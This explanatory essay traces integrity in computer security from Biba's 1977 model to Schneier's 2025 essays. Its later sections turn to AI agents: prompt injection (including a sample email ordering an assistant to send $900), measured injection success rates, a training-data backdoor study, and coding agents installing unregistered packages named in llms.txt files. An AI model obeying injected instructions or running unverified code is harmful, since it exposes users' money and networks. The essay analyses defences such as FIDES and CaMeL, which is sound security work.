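# Bruce Schneier's "Age of Integrity": The CIA Triad and the Security of AI Systems

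## Integrity in computer security before 2025

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers and their data against misuse. Textbooks usually list three goals, called the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer who designed the Blowfish cipher, wrote the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and has taught at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has written about security for the general public since the 1990s. In 2025 he argued that integrity must now come first of the three, because AI agents (AI models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task) act on data they cannot check.

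A medical record that lists a penicillin allergy can illustrate the three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the record, and a receptionist who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity violates it. Integrity, in the narrow sense, means that nobody changes data or programs without authorisation. An intruder who deletes the allergy violates integrity, even without reading the rest of the file. Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them, and a criminal who locks the hospital's files for ransom violates it. A doctor can tell when a record is locked, but would prescribe penicillin after reading the altered record because it looks like any other.

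If the doctor mistypes the allergy, the record still has integrity in the narrow sense, because nobody has done anything unauthorised. Schneier's broader sense requires data and computation to be correct from collection to deletion, whether the threat is an attack or a mistake. Most of the early technical work concerned the narrow sense.

The threefold division goes back at least to the early 1970s. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on shared computers, sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They credited the scheme to security specialists such as James Anderson, whose firm had produced a planning study for the US Air Force in 1972. By "unauthorised" they meant contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information, and the intruder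 may well be a legitimate user of the same machine. Their examples of denial of use included crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. They did not rank the three violations, and their definition of protection excluded features that serve only to prevent mistakes.

### Secrecy first

The US military, which paid for much of the early research, put confidentiality first. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, built a mathematical model of a secure computer for the Air Force at MITRE, a non-profit research corporation. They wrote that they were interested in security "in the usual military and governmental senses", meaning classifications and the need to know, and they defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information.

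The Bell–LaPadula model, as it developed over the following years, has two main rules. A program may read only what is classified at or below its own level, and it may write only at or above that level. For example, a general's program running at Secret may read an Unclassified weather report but not write to it, and a clerk's Unclassified program may not read the Secret war plan. The second rule protects against Trojan horses, which are useful programs with a hidden malicious function. If the general runs an infected text editor, it runs with the general's clearance, and without the rule it could copy the war plan into a file that anyone may open.

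The US Department of Defense (1985) made this way of thinking into a purchasing standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which engineers called the Orange Book after its cover. It graded computer systems from D (lowest) to A and specified what manufacturers should build, "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". To limit leaks, it included guidance on covert channels, which are indirect ways for one program to signal to another, such as varying how long an operation takes. The Department of Defense considered a channel of more than 100 bits per second high and one of less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. The standard also required integrity for the protection mechanism and the classification labels, which nobody was to tamper with, but the purpose was to protect secrecy.

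In *Integrity-Oriented Control Objectives* (1991), analysts working for the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations, wrote that the Orange Book criteria covered only confidentiality, and they drafted changes to add integrity. They cited 17 existing laws, circulars and directives that bore on integrity, including the Privacy Act of 1974 and a 1982 act on the financial integrity of federal agencies. The original policy objective covered access to information and its dissemination. The draft covered information from its origination to its disposal, which is close to the span of Schneier's broad sense of integrity. The Center offered the draft as a "strawman" for debate, not as a new standard.

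### Biba's rules

Kenneth Biba described the gap in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), 14 years before the 1991 draft tried to fill it. The secrecy rules alone permit information to move upward, so the clerk's Unclassified program may write into the Secret war plan. The clerk can therefore ruin the plan without being able to read it.

Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. It is useful to many unimportant programs, so everyone should be able to read it. In a national emergency, military logistics would depend on it, so almost nobody should be able to change it. No single secrecy level can express both requirements. Biba therefore gave every program and file a second label, an integrity level, based on how much damage sabotaging the information could do.

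He also distinguished direct threats from indirect ones, comparing them to attacking someone with a knife and poisoning their food. In a computer, a hostile program that overwrites an important file is a direct threat. The threat is indirect when a trusted program takes in bad data or a bad subroutine and then does the damage itself.

The best known of Biba's proposals, the strict integrity policy, turns the secrecy rules upside down. Write *i*(*p*) for the integrity level of a program and *i*(*f*) for that of a file. Then:

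- *p* may read *f* only if *i*(*p*) ≤ *i*(*f*), so no program reads from a lower level;
- *p* may write to *f* only if *i*(*f*) ≤ *i*(*p*), so no program writes to a higher one.

In the hospital example, patient records and the program that manages them are High, and everything that arrives from outside is Low. The integrity rules allow the mail program, which is Low, to read the records but not alter them (secrecy needs its own rules). The records program can write a summary into a Low file, but it cannot open a mail attachment. An attacker who sends in a forged list of allergies therefore cannot change the records, because the mail program cannot write to them and the records program cannot read the forgery.

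The guarantee also holds for longer chains. If a program *p* carries information from file *f*₁ to file *f*₂, the two rules together give *i*(*f*₂) ≤ *i*(*p*) ≤ *i*(*f*₁). The same inequality applies at every further step, so information can never end up at a higher level than the one it started from. Biba acknowledged that programs lose access to a great deal of material as a result. The rules block a genuine laboratory result from outside the hospital as well as the forgery.

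The low-water-mark policy is more permissive about reading. A program may read anything, but each time it reads a file its own level falls to the lower of the two:

new *i*(*p*) = min(*i*(*p*), *i*(*f*))

A program may still write only at or below its current level. In the hospital, the records program starts at High and opens the Low attachment. The system allows this but drops the program to Low. The forgery has reached the program but cannot spread to the patient records, because the program can now write only to Low files.

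Biba called the behaviour of this policy "rather disagreeable". A program can lock itself out of files it needs by reading the wrong data, and must then be restarted. Yet if the records program had updated the records before opening the attachment, both steps would have succeeded. Biba also considered a variant in which the level of the written file falls too, but thought it ill-suited to real systems. Under that variant, the forgery enters the patient record, and the record's new Low label makes the damage visible but doesn't prevent it. Careless programs would also eventually reduce everything to the lowest level.

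A looser option, the ring policy, forbids a program from writing to data at a higher integrity level but lets it read data at any level, leaving the program responsible for checking what it reads. Microsoft brought a similar policy to ordinary users in 2007 with Windows Vista, which ran the Internet Explorer browser at a "Low" integrity level, so that an attacker who took over the browser should not have been able to change system files. Designers of AI agents have since returned to labels of this kind.

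None of these policies provides a way to check whether information is true. In his report for MITRE, Biba compared a system with integrity to a person with integrity, who behaves consistently with some standard, whether or not the standard is good. He left errors inside a program to program verification, which he assumed had already been done, and set out to protect the program from malicious modification afterwards. A High file with many unintentional errors therefore stays High, and every program at High may rely on it.

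### The commercial case

Ten years later, in 1987, the argument for integrity came from accountancy. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security policy, and argued that businesses care less about who reads their data than about fraud and error in it. A company is more likely to survive a competitor seeing its ledger than serious errors in the ledger itself.

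Clark and Wilson drew on bookkeeping and proposed well-formed transactions instead of levels. A clerk can change an account only through certified programs that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. They added separation of duty, so that the employee who orders goods is not the one who confirms delivery or approves payment. Biba's rules don't stop a dishonest clerk who is allowed to write to the ledger, but under Clark and Wilson's design that clerk would need an accomplice to get a false invoice through. Their version of integrity is also closer to Schneier's broad sense, because it covers whether the data are consistent with one another and with the outside world, which a stock-taker can check by counting the boxes in the warehouse.

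In October of the same year, some of the profession's main bodies held a three-day meeting at Bentley College in Massachusetts in response to the paper. The National Computer Security Center was among the sponsors. NIST, the US standards agency (then called the National Bureau of Standards), published the results as the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. By the end of the 1980s, integrity had formal models and commercial support, but the government's main standard for evaluating secure computers still measured secrecy.

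### Schneier's forecast of 2016

Schneier was ranking the three goals nearly a decade before his 2025 essays. In *Integrity and Availability Threats*, published in January 2016, he observed that the security industry had spent years trying to prevent data theft, and named the breaches at Sony, the adultery website Ashley Madison and the US government's personnel office. He expected the Internet of Things, everyday objects with built-in computers and network connections, to change the priorities. For example, an eavesdropper on a network of driverless cars learns where people are going, but an attacker who feeds the cars false information can make them crash, and one who disables the system can stop every car from starting.

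That July, Schneier's *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things* generalized the comparison, arguing that integrity and availability threats on the Internet of Things are "much worse than confidentiality threats". He gave three reasons. Software now controls physical things, many of them cheap, long-lived and hard to patch. These things are connected, so a flaw in one opens a way into others. They also increasingly act on their own, so attacks take effect at once and fewer people are involved who might notice that something is wrong. He counted pairs to show how connections multiply, and found that 100 interacting systems make about 5,000 interactions and 300 make 45,000. (For 1,000 systems he printed 12.5 million, but the same calculation gives about half a million, as a reader of his blog noticed.) These counts give the number of places where trouble could arise but not how many are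 dangerous, and Schneier expected most to be harmless.

For support, he quoted the annual threat assessments of the US Director of National Intelligence. The 2015 assessment noted that public discussion had focused on confidentiality and availability, and warned that attackers "might" in future do more to alter information, which would impair decisions by officials, executives and investors who could no longer trust it. The 2016 assessment said attackers would "almost certainly" do so, and that AI and connected devices would make the effects worse. Both used "integrity" to mean accuracy and reliability, a broader meaning than Biba's. They are good evidence that senior officials shared the worry, though they contain forecasts rather than counts of such attacks. The 2015 assessment treated confidentiality and availability as the familiar concerns and integrity as the future one, whereas Schneier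 in 2016 grouped integrity with availability.

In the January essay, Schneier also predicted that threats to integrity and availability "will spur legislative action in a way that privacy risks never have". He thought Congress would be forced to act, probably badly, once someone died from a hacked car or medical device, or a city lost its emergency phone line for a day.

The comparison failed almost at once in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broad privacy law, in December 2015. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU did not adopt the product-security law that the forecast called for, the Cyber Resilience Act, until 2024. That act requires makers of connected products to protect data, commands and programs against unauthorised modification and to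 keep essential functions available. Its main duties apply only from December 2027, and its highest fine is 2.5 per cent of turnover. The two laws overlap, however, because the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to protect its integrity.

The forecast was more accurate for the United States, which was its subject. By the end of 2024 Congress had passed no general privacy law, but it had passed two narrow laws on device security. A 2020 act set minimum standards for connected devices bought by the federal government, and a 2022 provision required manufacturers of connected medical devices to show regulators how they would handle security flaws. California passed laws on both privacy and device security in 2018. The push for the 2020 act came after a network of hijacked cameras and home routers knocked major websites offline in October 2016, an attack on availability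 in which nobody is known to have died. Lawmakers therefore acted on the threats Schneier described without waiting for the deaths he thought it would take. But the laws Congress passed were modest, and the strongest data law of the period was about privacy.

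## The 2025 essays and their account of security history

In 2016 Schneier expected attacks on integrity and availability to rise together. By 2025 he treated availability as the goal engineers had dealt with first, and integrity alone as the top priority. He argued this in three essays, two of them written with his colleague Davi Ottenheimer, a security executive.

*Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025), the first of the essays, appeared in March in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. It divided the history of the web into three eras, each with its own priority. In the Web 1.0 of the 1990s and early 2000s, availability mattered most because organisations were hurrying to put their material online. In Web 2.0, confidentiality mattered most because online shopping and social media filled the web with personal data. In the coming Web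 3.0, people would keep their own data instead of leaving it with large companies, and devices and AI agents would deal with one another directly. (Cryptocurrency companies use the similar name "Web3" for services built on blockchains.) Integrity would then matter most, because if a car brakes when another car reports ice, the report has to be true, and no human reads it first.

In April, Schneier repeated this history in *AI and Trust* (2025), a talk at the RSA Conference, and predicted that integrity would be the key security problem of the next decade.

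In the next essay, *The Age of Integrity*, published in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Schneier (2025) described the history as a series of questions about the internet instead of eras of the web. In the 1960s, the internet's designers asked whether they could build an available network in a world of availability failures. More recently, engineers asked the same about confidentiality. Schneier proposed that they now ask whether they can build "an integrous network in a world of integrity failures", and thought the answer was not obvious.

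"Integrous" means having integrity. Schneier wanted the word because a system can be called available or confidential, but English has no common adjective for integrity. The *Oxford English Dictionary* marks the word as obsolete, and a reader of Schneier's blog posted the dictionary's example, from 1657: "That an action be good, the cause ought to be integrous."

In August, Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025) returned to the three webs in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, published in *IEEE Spectrum*. They compared security to a house, where people first need shelter, then locks on the doors, and only then think about whether everything inside is as it should be. They expected AI agents to make payments and run critical infrastructure with little human oversight, and argued that these agents might miss warning signs that a person would sometimes catch.

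### What the essays count as integrity

All three essays use integrity in the broad sense, in which data must be correct from collection to deletion. Schneier counts the undo button as an integrity measure, along with the reboot, which returns a computer to a known good state. In his view, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has breached integrity even if nobody tampers with the data, just as a website that exposes personal data has breached privacy even if nobody looks. By this standard, a hospital database with no checks is in breach even if every record happens to be right.

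Ottenheimer and Schneier divide integrity into four parts:

- **Input integrity** concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters a system. In October 2021 one mistaken command, which automated checks missed, took Facebook offline worldwide for about six hours. As safeguards they propose authenticating sources, signing sensor data cryptographically and comparing several independent inputs.
- **Processing integrity** means that a system turns inputs into outputs correctly. In 2003 a process in an electricity control room failed to refresh, and a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada. They put the number of people affected at 55 million (the official inquiry estimated 50 million) and the damage at more than $6 billion. They recommend mathematical proof that algorithms are correct, cryptographic protection for AI models and monitoring for odd behaviour.
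- **Storage integrity** means that information stays correct while a system stores or transmits it. In January 2023 a corrupted database file led the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights, and airlines cancelled more than 1,300. The safeguards here are cryptography that reveals any change, distributed storage and backups.
- **Contextual integrity** means that information flows only as the norms of its setting allow. The idea comes from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum. Their example is hypothetical: a smart speaker listens to family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles. They would limit data to its intended purpose and enforce the limit technically.

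The problem with the smart speaker is who uses its recordings and for what purpose. This is closer to a confidentiality problem than a correctness problem, since the recordings may be perfectly accurate.

Ottenheimer and Schneier also list ten integrity failures:

| Failure | Their category | What happened | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Processing | A 64-bit velocity value did not fit into 16 bits, and the $370 million rocket destroyed itself | No |
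| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Processing | One program supplied pound-seconds, another expected newton-seconds, and NASA lost a $328 million spacecraft | No |
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Processing | Users got Microsoft's chatbot to repeat offensive messages | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Input | Faulty sensor data led the flight software to push the nose down until the plane crashed | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Storage | Russian hackers slipped malicious code into software that went to 18,000 customers | Yes |
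| ChatGPT, 2023 | Storage | A bug showed users other people's conversations | No |
| Midjourney, 2023 | Contextual | The image generator drew chief executives as white men whatever the prompt | No |
| Prompt injection, 2023 onwards | Input | Hidden text in emails, documents and websites hijacked AI assistants | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Processing | A faulty security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | No |
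| Voice-clone scams, 2024 | Input and processing | Scammers imitated relatives' voices to get money | Yes |

Six of the ten cases had no attacker, and only SolarWinds clearly involved someone changing a program without authorisation. Some of the labels are doubtful. The ChatGPT bug exposed private conversations, so it was primarily a breach of confidentiality. Midjourney's pictures were biased, but no information went anywhere it shouldn't have, so they don't fit the definition of a contextual integrity failure.

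The cases also show which safeguards would have helped and which would not. The flight software on the 737 MAX relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing later changed it to compare two, which is the cross-checking that Ottenheimer and Schneier recommend. Signing the sensor's data would not have helped, because a signature on a false reading only shows which sensor produced it. At SolarWinds, the hackers altered the software before the company signed it, so customers received malicious code with a valid signature. Authentication would not have stopped Facebook's mistaken command either, because an authorized engineer issued it.

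Schneier presents much of this as unfinished research. In *The Age of Integrity*, he asks how to test and measure integrity, how to build verifiable sensors with auditable outputs, and how to recover from a breach. Availability is easier to measure. For example, a website that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for just under nine hours a year. To give a similar figure for the accuracy of medical records, a hospital would have to check a sample against the patients themselves.

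Recovery is hard because the damage spreads before anyone notices. The SolarWinds hack, for example, went undetected for 14 months. Suppose someone alters a hospital's allergy records in March and the hospital discovers this later. It can restore a backup from February, but it loses every genuine entry made since, and it still has to find the patients whom doctors treated based on the false records.

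In August, Ottenheimer and Schneier expanded the research list to include standard metrics for certification, and interfaces that show people how far they can trust a system's data. They also wrote that "the tools for building systems with integrity already exist". That is true of signatures, backups and audit logs, but not of the measurements and recovery methods they were asking researchers to find.

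### How well the history holds up

The order is wrong for computer security as a whole. The US military put secrecy first in the 1970s, long before the web existed, and Clark and Wilson (1987) observed in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that most discussion of computer security still concerned disclosure. The order also doesn't follow from the nature of the goals, contrary to what the comparison with a house suggests. A bank needs correct balances from its first day, and an aircraft needs correct altitude readings whether or not they are secret.

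The version about the internet is more accurate about availability. David Clark, who led the development of the internet's protocols in the 1980s, wrote in 1988 that the main goal had been to connect existing networks, and that the next was to keep communication going when parts of them failed. But the designers also dealt with one kind of integrity from the start. Since the 1970s, the internet's main transport protocol has attached a checksum, a number calculated from the data, to each packet so the receiving computer can detect accidental damage. Schneier counts this kind of error detection as an integrity measure.

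The version about the web uses "availability" in a looser sense than the security term. The rush to digitise in the 1990s made information available by publishing it, but a library could put its whole catalogue online on a server that often crashed.

Confidentiality is also an odd label for Web 2.0. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier called surveillance and manipulation the internet's business models. Facebook, founded in 2004, did not encrypt all its users' connections by default until 2013. The label fits only if confidentiality means protecting customers' data from outsiders, not from the companies that collected it.

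#### "A new idea"

After defining integrity, Ottenheimer and Schneier write, "It's a new idea." This cannot be true of integrity in the narrow sense, because Biba's formal model dates from 1977. Their own examples, such as checksums and the undo button, are also decades old, and the sentence may be a slip for "It's not a new idea." SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), a report on a later talk by Schneier, dates many digital integrity methods to the 1960s or 1970s.

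The broad sense is not new either. At the October 1987 workshop, whose results NIST published in 1989, one group discussed how to check that a computer's records match reality. The group suggested borrowing a method from auditors, who write to a company's customers to confirm that the transactions in its books took place.

NIST held another workshop in January 1989, on data integrity, with 66 participants. According to Ruthberg and Polk (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, the participants could not agree on a definition of integrity and debated whether it was a matter of degree. They did agree on a list of objectives, which included "real world" correspondence, recoverability and the prevention of missing, wrong or extra data. They wanted, among other mechanisms, a way to measure the attributes of data. They opposed writing an Orange Book for integrity because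 they thought it was premature, and the group working on models found that the theory of confidentiality did not transfer well to integrity.

Schneier asked about measurement and recovery 36 years after a government workshop listed both. This undermines the claim of novelty but supports his complaint that there has been too little research on integrity.

#### Encryption and outages

In October 2025, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan gave an even shorter version of this history in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security. They wrote that the field had addressed availability through replication and decentralisation, and confidentiality through authenticated encryption, and now had to address integrity. But authenticated encryption also protects integrity, as its name suggests.

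Encryption alone can hide a message without protecting it from changes. A simple cipher combines each bit of the message *m* with a bit of a secret key *k*:

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. An attacker who intercepts *c* cannot read it, but can flip chosen bits by sending *c* ⊕ *d* instead. The recipient then decrypts

(*c* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* = *m* ⊕ *d*

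In the standard code for text, the digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can therefore turn $100 into $900 without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, a short value that the sender calculates from the message with a secret key. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the recipient rejects the message.

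Schneier had made the connection himself ten years earlier, when *Threats to Information Integrity* (Schneier, 2015) treated a US intelligence warning about altered data as an argument for strong cryptography. An authentication tag, however, proves only that the message arrived as the sender wrote it. If a fraudster persuades a customer to send $900, the encrypted order is authentic and the bank pays. Web companies have solved much of the narrow integrity problem for data in transit, but the broad one remains.

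Availability is not a solved problem either. In 2017 Schneier classed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a threat to availability. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US payment processor, disrupted pharmacies and hospitals for weeks. The essays' own examples of Facebook's mistaken command, the 2003 blackout, the grounded flights and the CrowdStrike update all involved outages too. Ottenheimer and Schneier classify them by cause, as integrity failures, but in each case people lost the use of a service. If bad data and faulty updates are a leading cause of outages, work on integrity is also work on availability, and the two do not belong to separate eras.

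#### A narrower claim

The history is easier to defend as an account of where attention and money went on the web than of what researchers knew. Companies first competed to get online. Then, as they collected personal data, thefts of that data became the security failures that made headlines. In 2016 Schneier wrote that internet threats had so far "largely been about confidentiality". Researchers could have understood integrity since the 1970s even while companies spent their security budgets on preventing leaks.

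This reading also fits the record of the 1980s, when specialists debated integrity but the government's purchasing standard rewarded secrecy. The reading is still only plausible, because none of the three essays gives figures for spending, staff or research. The case for integrity does not depend on this history, since an AI agent that pays false invoices does harm whichever goal came first in the 1990s.

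### Web 3.0, Solid and Inrupt

The essays argue for both integrity and decentralising the web. Two recommend Solid, a protocol invented by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (Ottenheimer and Schneier, 2025) describes how Solid separates data from applications. A person keeps their data in a personal store, hosted wherever they like, and gives each application permission to use particular parts of it. A fitness app and a doctor's app could then use the same record of the person's weight, instead of each company keeping its own.

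Schneier and Ottenheimer both had a commercial interest in Solid. In *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* (2024), Schneier disclosed that he was chief of security architecture at Inrupt, a company that Berners-Lee co-founded to commercialise the protocol. Ottenheimer was Inrupt's vice-president of trust and digital ethics. The March essay named four areas in which integrity is paramount: detailed control over access, authentication, transparent data ownership and standard interfaces. A month later, Inrupt's *Data Integrity* (2025) presented the same four as features of the company's product, Agentic Wallets.

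Schneier also overstated Solid's official standing when he called it a "W3C standard" in *AI and Trust*. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets standards for the web. In a July 2022 message that Philip Sheldrake quoted on a W3C mailing list, Berners-Lee described the technical side of Solid as "basically a W3C Community group". Such groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. W3C set up a working group in 2024 to develop a standard from Solid, but the group had not finished when Schneier gave his talk.

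This is a reason to check whether decentralised storage follows from Schneier's argument for integrity. It does not make that argument wrong, and he could make it without the product, since he does not mention Solid in *The Age of Integrity*.

In the same message, Berners-Lee wrote that Solid gives the web a single sign-in, access control and a common way for applications to read and write data. These features help with integrity in the narrow sense by determining who can change a record, but they do not show whether the record is true. Only one of the March essay's four areas, transparent ownership, helps much with showing that. It includes a trail of where data came from and how others used it.

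Ottenheimer and Schneier make one argument connecting Solid to accuracy. Companies hold hundreds of often contradictory profiles of the same person, and a single store would replace them with one version that the person can correct. A patient with a wrong allergy on file would need to fix it only once. But a mistake in that store would reach every application that relies on it.

The person a record describes may also be the wrong person to control it. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier gives bank balances and criminal records as examples of data that attackers might alter. The account holder and the convict have the clearest motive to alter them. A bank or court could solve this by signing the record, so that any change by the owner would invalidate the signature. W3C's verifiable credentials standard, which Schneier and Ottenheimer also recommend, already supports this. The protection then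 comes from the signature, which works equally well in the bank's own database. A signature also cannot stop the owner from leaving out an unwelcome record, although the essays include completeness in their definition of integrity.

Distributed storage helps when a server fails or someone damages one copy of a file. A company can get the same protection by keeping copies in several of its own data centres, without giving its customers control. Most AI agents in wide use in 2025 and 2026 ran on models in the data centres of a few large companies, and they needed trustworthy data before Web 3.0 arrived.

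## What the argument means for AI agents

An AI agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages and files, and any of it can change what the agent does. Schneier's argument about integrity depends heavily on this weakness, which comes from the way language models process text.

### Why a language model confuses data with commands

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step of a task, the software that runs an agent builds this sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read so far, such as an email. Markers show where the user's request ends and the email begins. Training makes models tend to give the user's words more weight, but nothing forces them to treat the email only as data. An instruction in the email can therefore redirect the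 agent. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack "prompt injection" in September 2022.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a website's form and the website passes it to the database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Nobody knows a reliable way to do the same inside a language model, as Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

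In an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier go through the usual patches. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text or tell the model which instructions take priority, but an attacker can write the same delimiters or claim that priority. The model also can't ignore every instruction it reads, because a user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list wants it to follow the list.

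### Four stages, four failures

The essay borrows the OODA loop from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described air combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd argued that a pilot gains an advantage by completing the cycle faster than the opponent. Speed doesn't help an AI agent when its opponent wrote the web page it is reading, and a faster cycle leaves less time to check what the page says.

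At the first stage, observation, the typical failure is prompt injection. How often it succeeds depends on what the agent is doing. Anthropic published success rates in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

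Later models resisted attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), an agency citing the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported that attacks which adapt to the model's defences succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time in coding, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), found few failures when attacks came directly through the chat but more when they came through tools and outside content, which is how agents mostly encounter them.

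A low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each malicious email has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The second stage, orientation, depends on what the model learned in training, which an attacker can corrupt by data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers and others in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. In this case, the trigger made the models produce gibberish. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included the poisoned documents. The number of documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as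 much data as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed more than 20 times as many documents for the largest models.

The backdoor in this experiment was harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small for a modern model. Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that a few documents might poison a model of any size therefore goes beyond the evidence. But they also describe a 2025 case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

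Raghavan and Schneier warn that an attacker could compromise the third stage, decision, by tampering with fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. If someone did this to make a purchasing agent favour one supplier, the agent could buy from the wrong company even if every price it read was correct. Agents can also decide badly without any attacker.

At the last stage, action, an agent may run a command without finding out what it will do. Coding agents did this in a test involving llms.txt files, reported in August 2026. These files summarise a website for AI models, under a convention proposed in 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them and found prompt injections in a few.

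Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up test packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Schneier (2026) quoted the results in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. A Fortune 500 company's machine contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents involved.

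The instructions were on the companies' own websites and could have been harmless when written, so this was not prompt injection. They become dangerous when a stranger claims the missing name. The figures show that an authentic instruction can be unsafe to follow, but not how often agents make this mistake, because nobody counted the agents that read the files and installed nothing.

Raghavan and Schneier conclude from this that designers face a trilemma, because an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart agent acts on inputs it has not verified. A smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly, because AI cannot be trusted to do the checking. A fast and secure agent has to use a deliberately limited model.

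### Refusing a payment

Several groups accept that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and build software around it to limit the damage. The simplest version uses two labels, High and Low. Suppose an assistant can read email and make payments. Its software labels the user's requests High and incoming email Low. The software follows Biba's low-water-mark policy, so reading Low data lowers the assistant to Low, and the software allows payments only when the assistant is at High.

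The user asks for a summary of the day's email. The assistant starts at High and drops to Low when it opens the messages. One message says to send $900 to a certain account, and the model wrongly treats this as an instruction and requests the payment. The software refuses because the assistant is at Low, without having to recognise the message as an attack.

The next day the user writes, "Pay the plumber's bill. The details are in the email." The bill is genuine, but the assistant has to read the email to find the amount and account number, so it falls to Low and the software refuses again.

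Microsoft's FIDES is designed to avoid the second refusal by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives each piece of data one label for integrity and another for who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward the email without reading it, so the model's integrity level stays High.

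If the main model needs information about the email, it can query a second model that has no tools. An attacker may manipulate the second model too, but FIDES can restrict its answer to yes or no. For example, if the query is whether the email contains a meeting request, the attacker controls only one bit of the main model's input.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and fills in the missing values. An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but cannot give the privileged model instructions.

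Willison had proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, and the CaMeL team found a gap in his design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, so the assistant follows the same plan but sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore checks where the address came from before sending the document, and can ask the user to approve an address from an untrusted source.

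With either system, the decision to pay the plumber can come from the user, but the account number comes from the email. A genuine bill and a forged one would both arrive in emails labelled Low, so a rule based on that label must either accept both or block both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that payments directed by a document were among the few cases that four independently designed systems left unresolved, and suggests that this is the limit of defences that track where information flows.

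### What the protection costs

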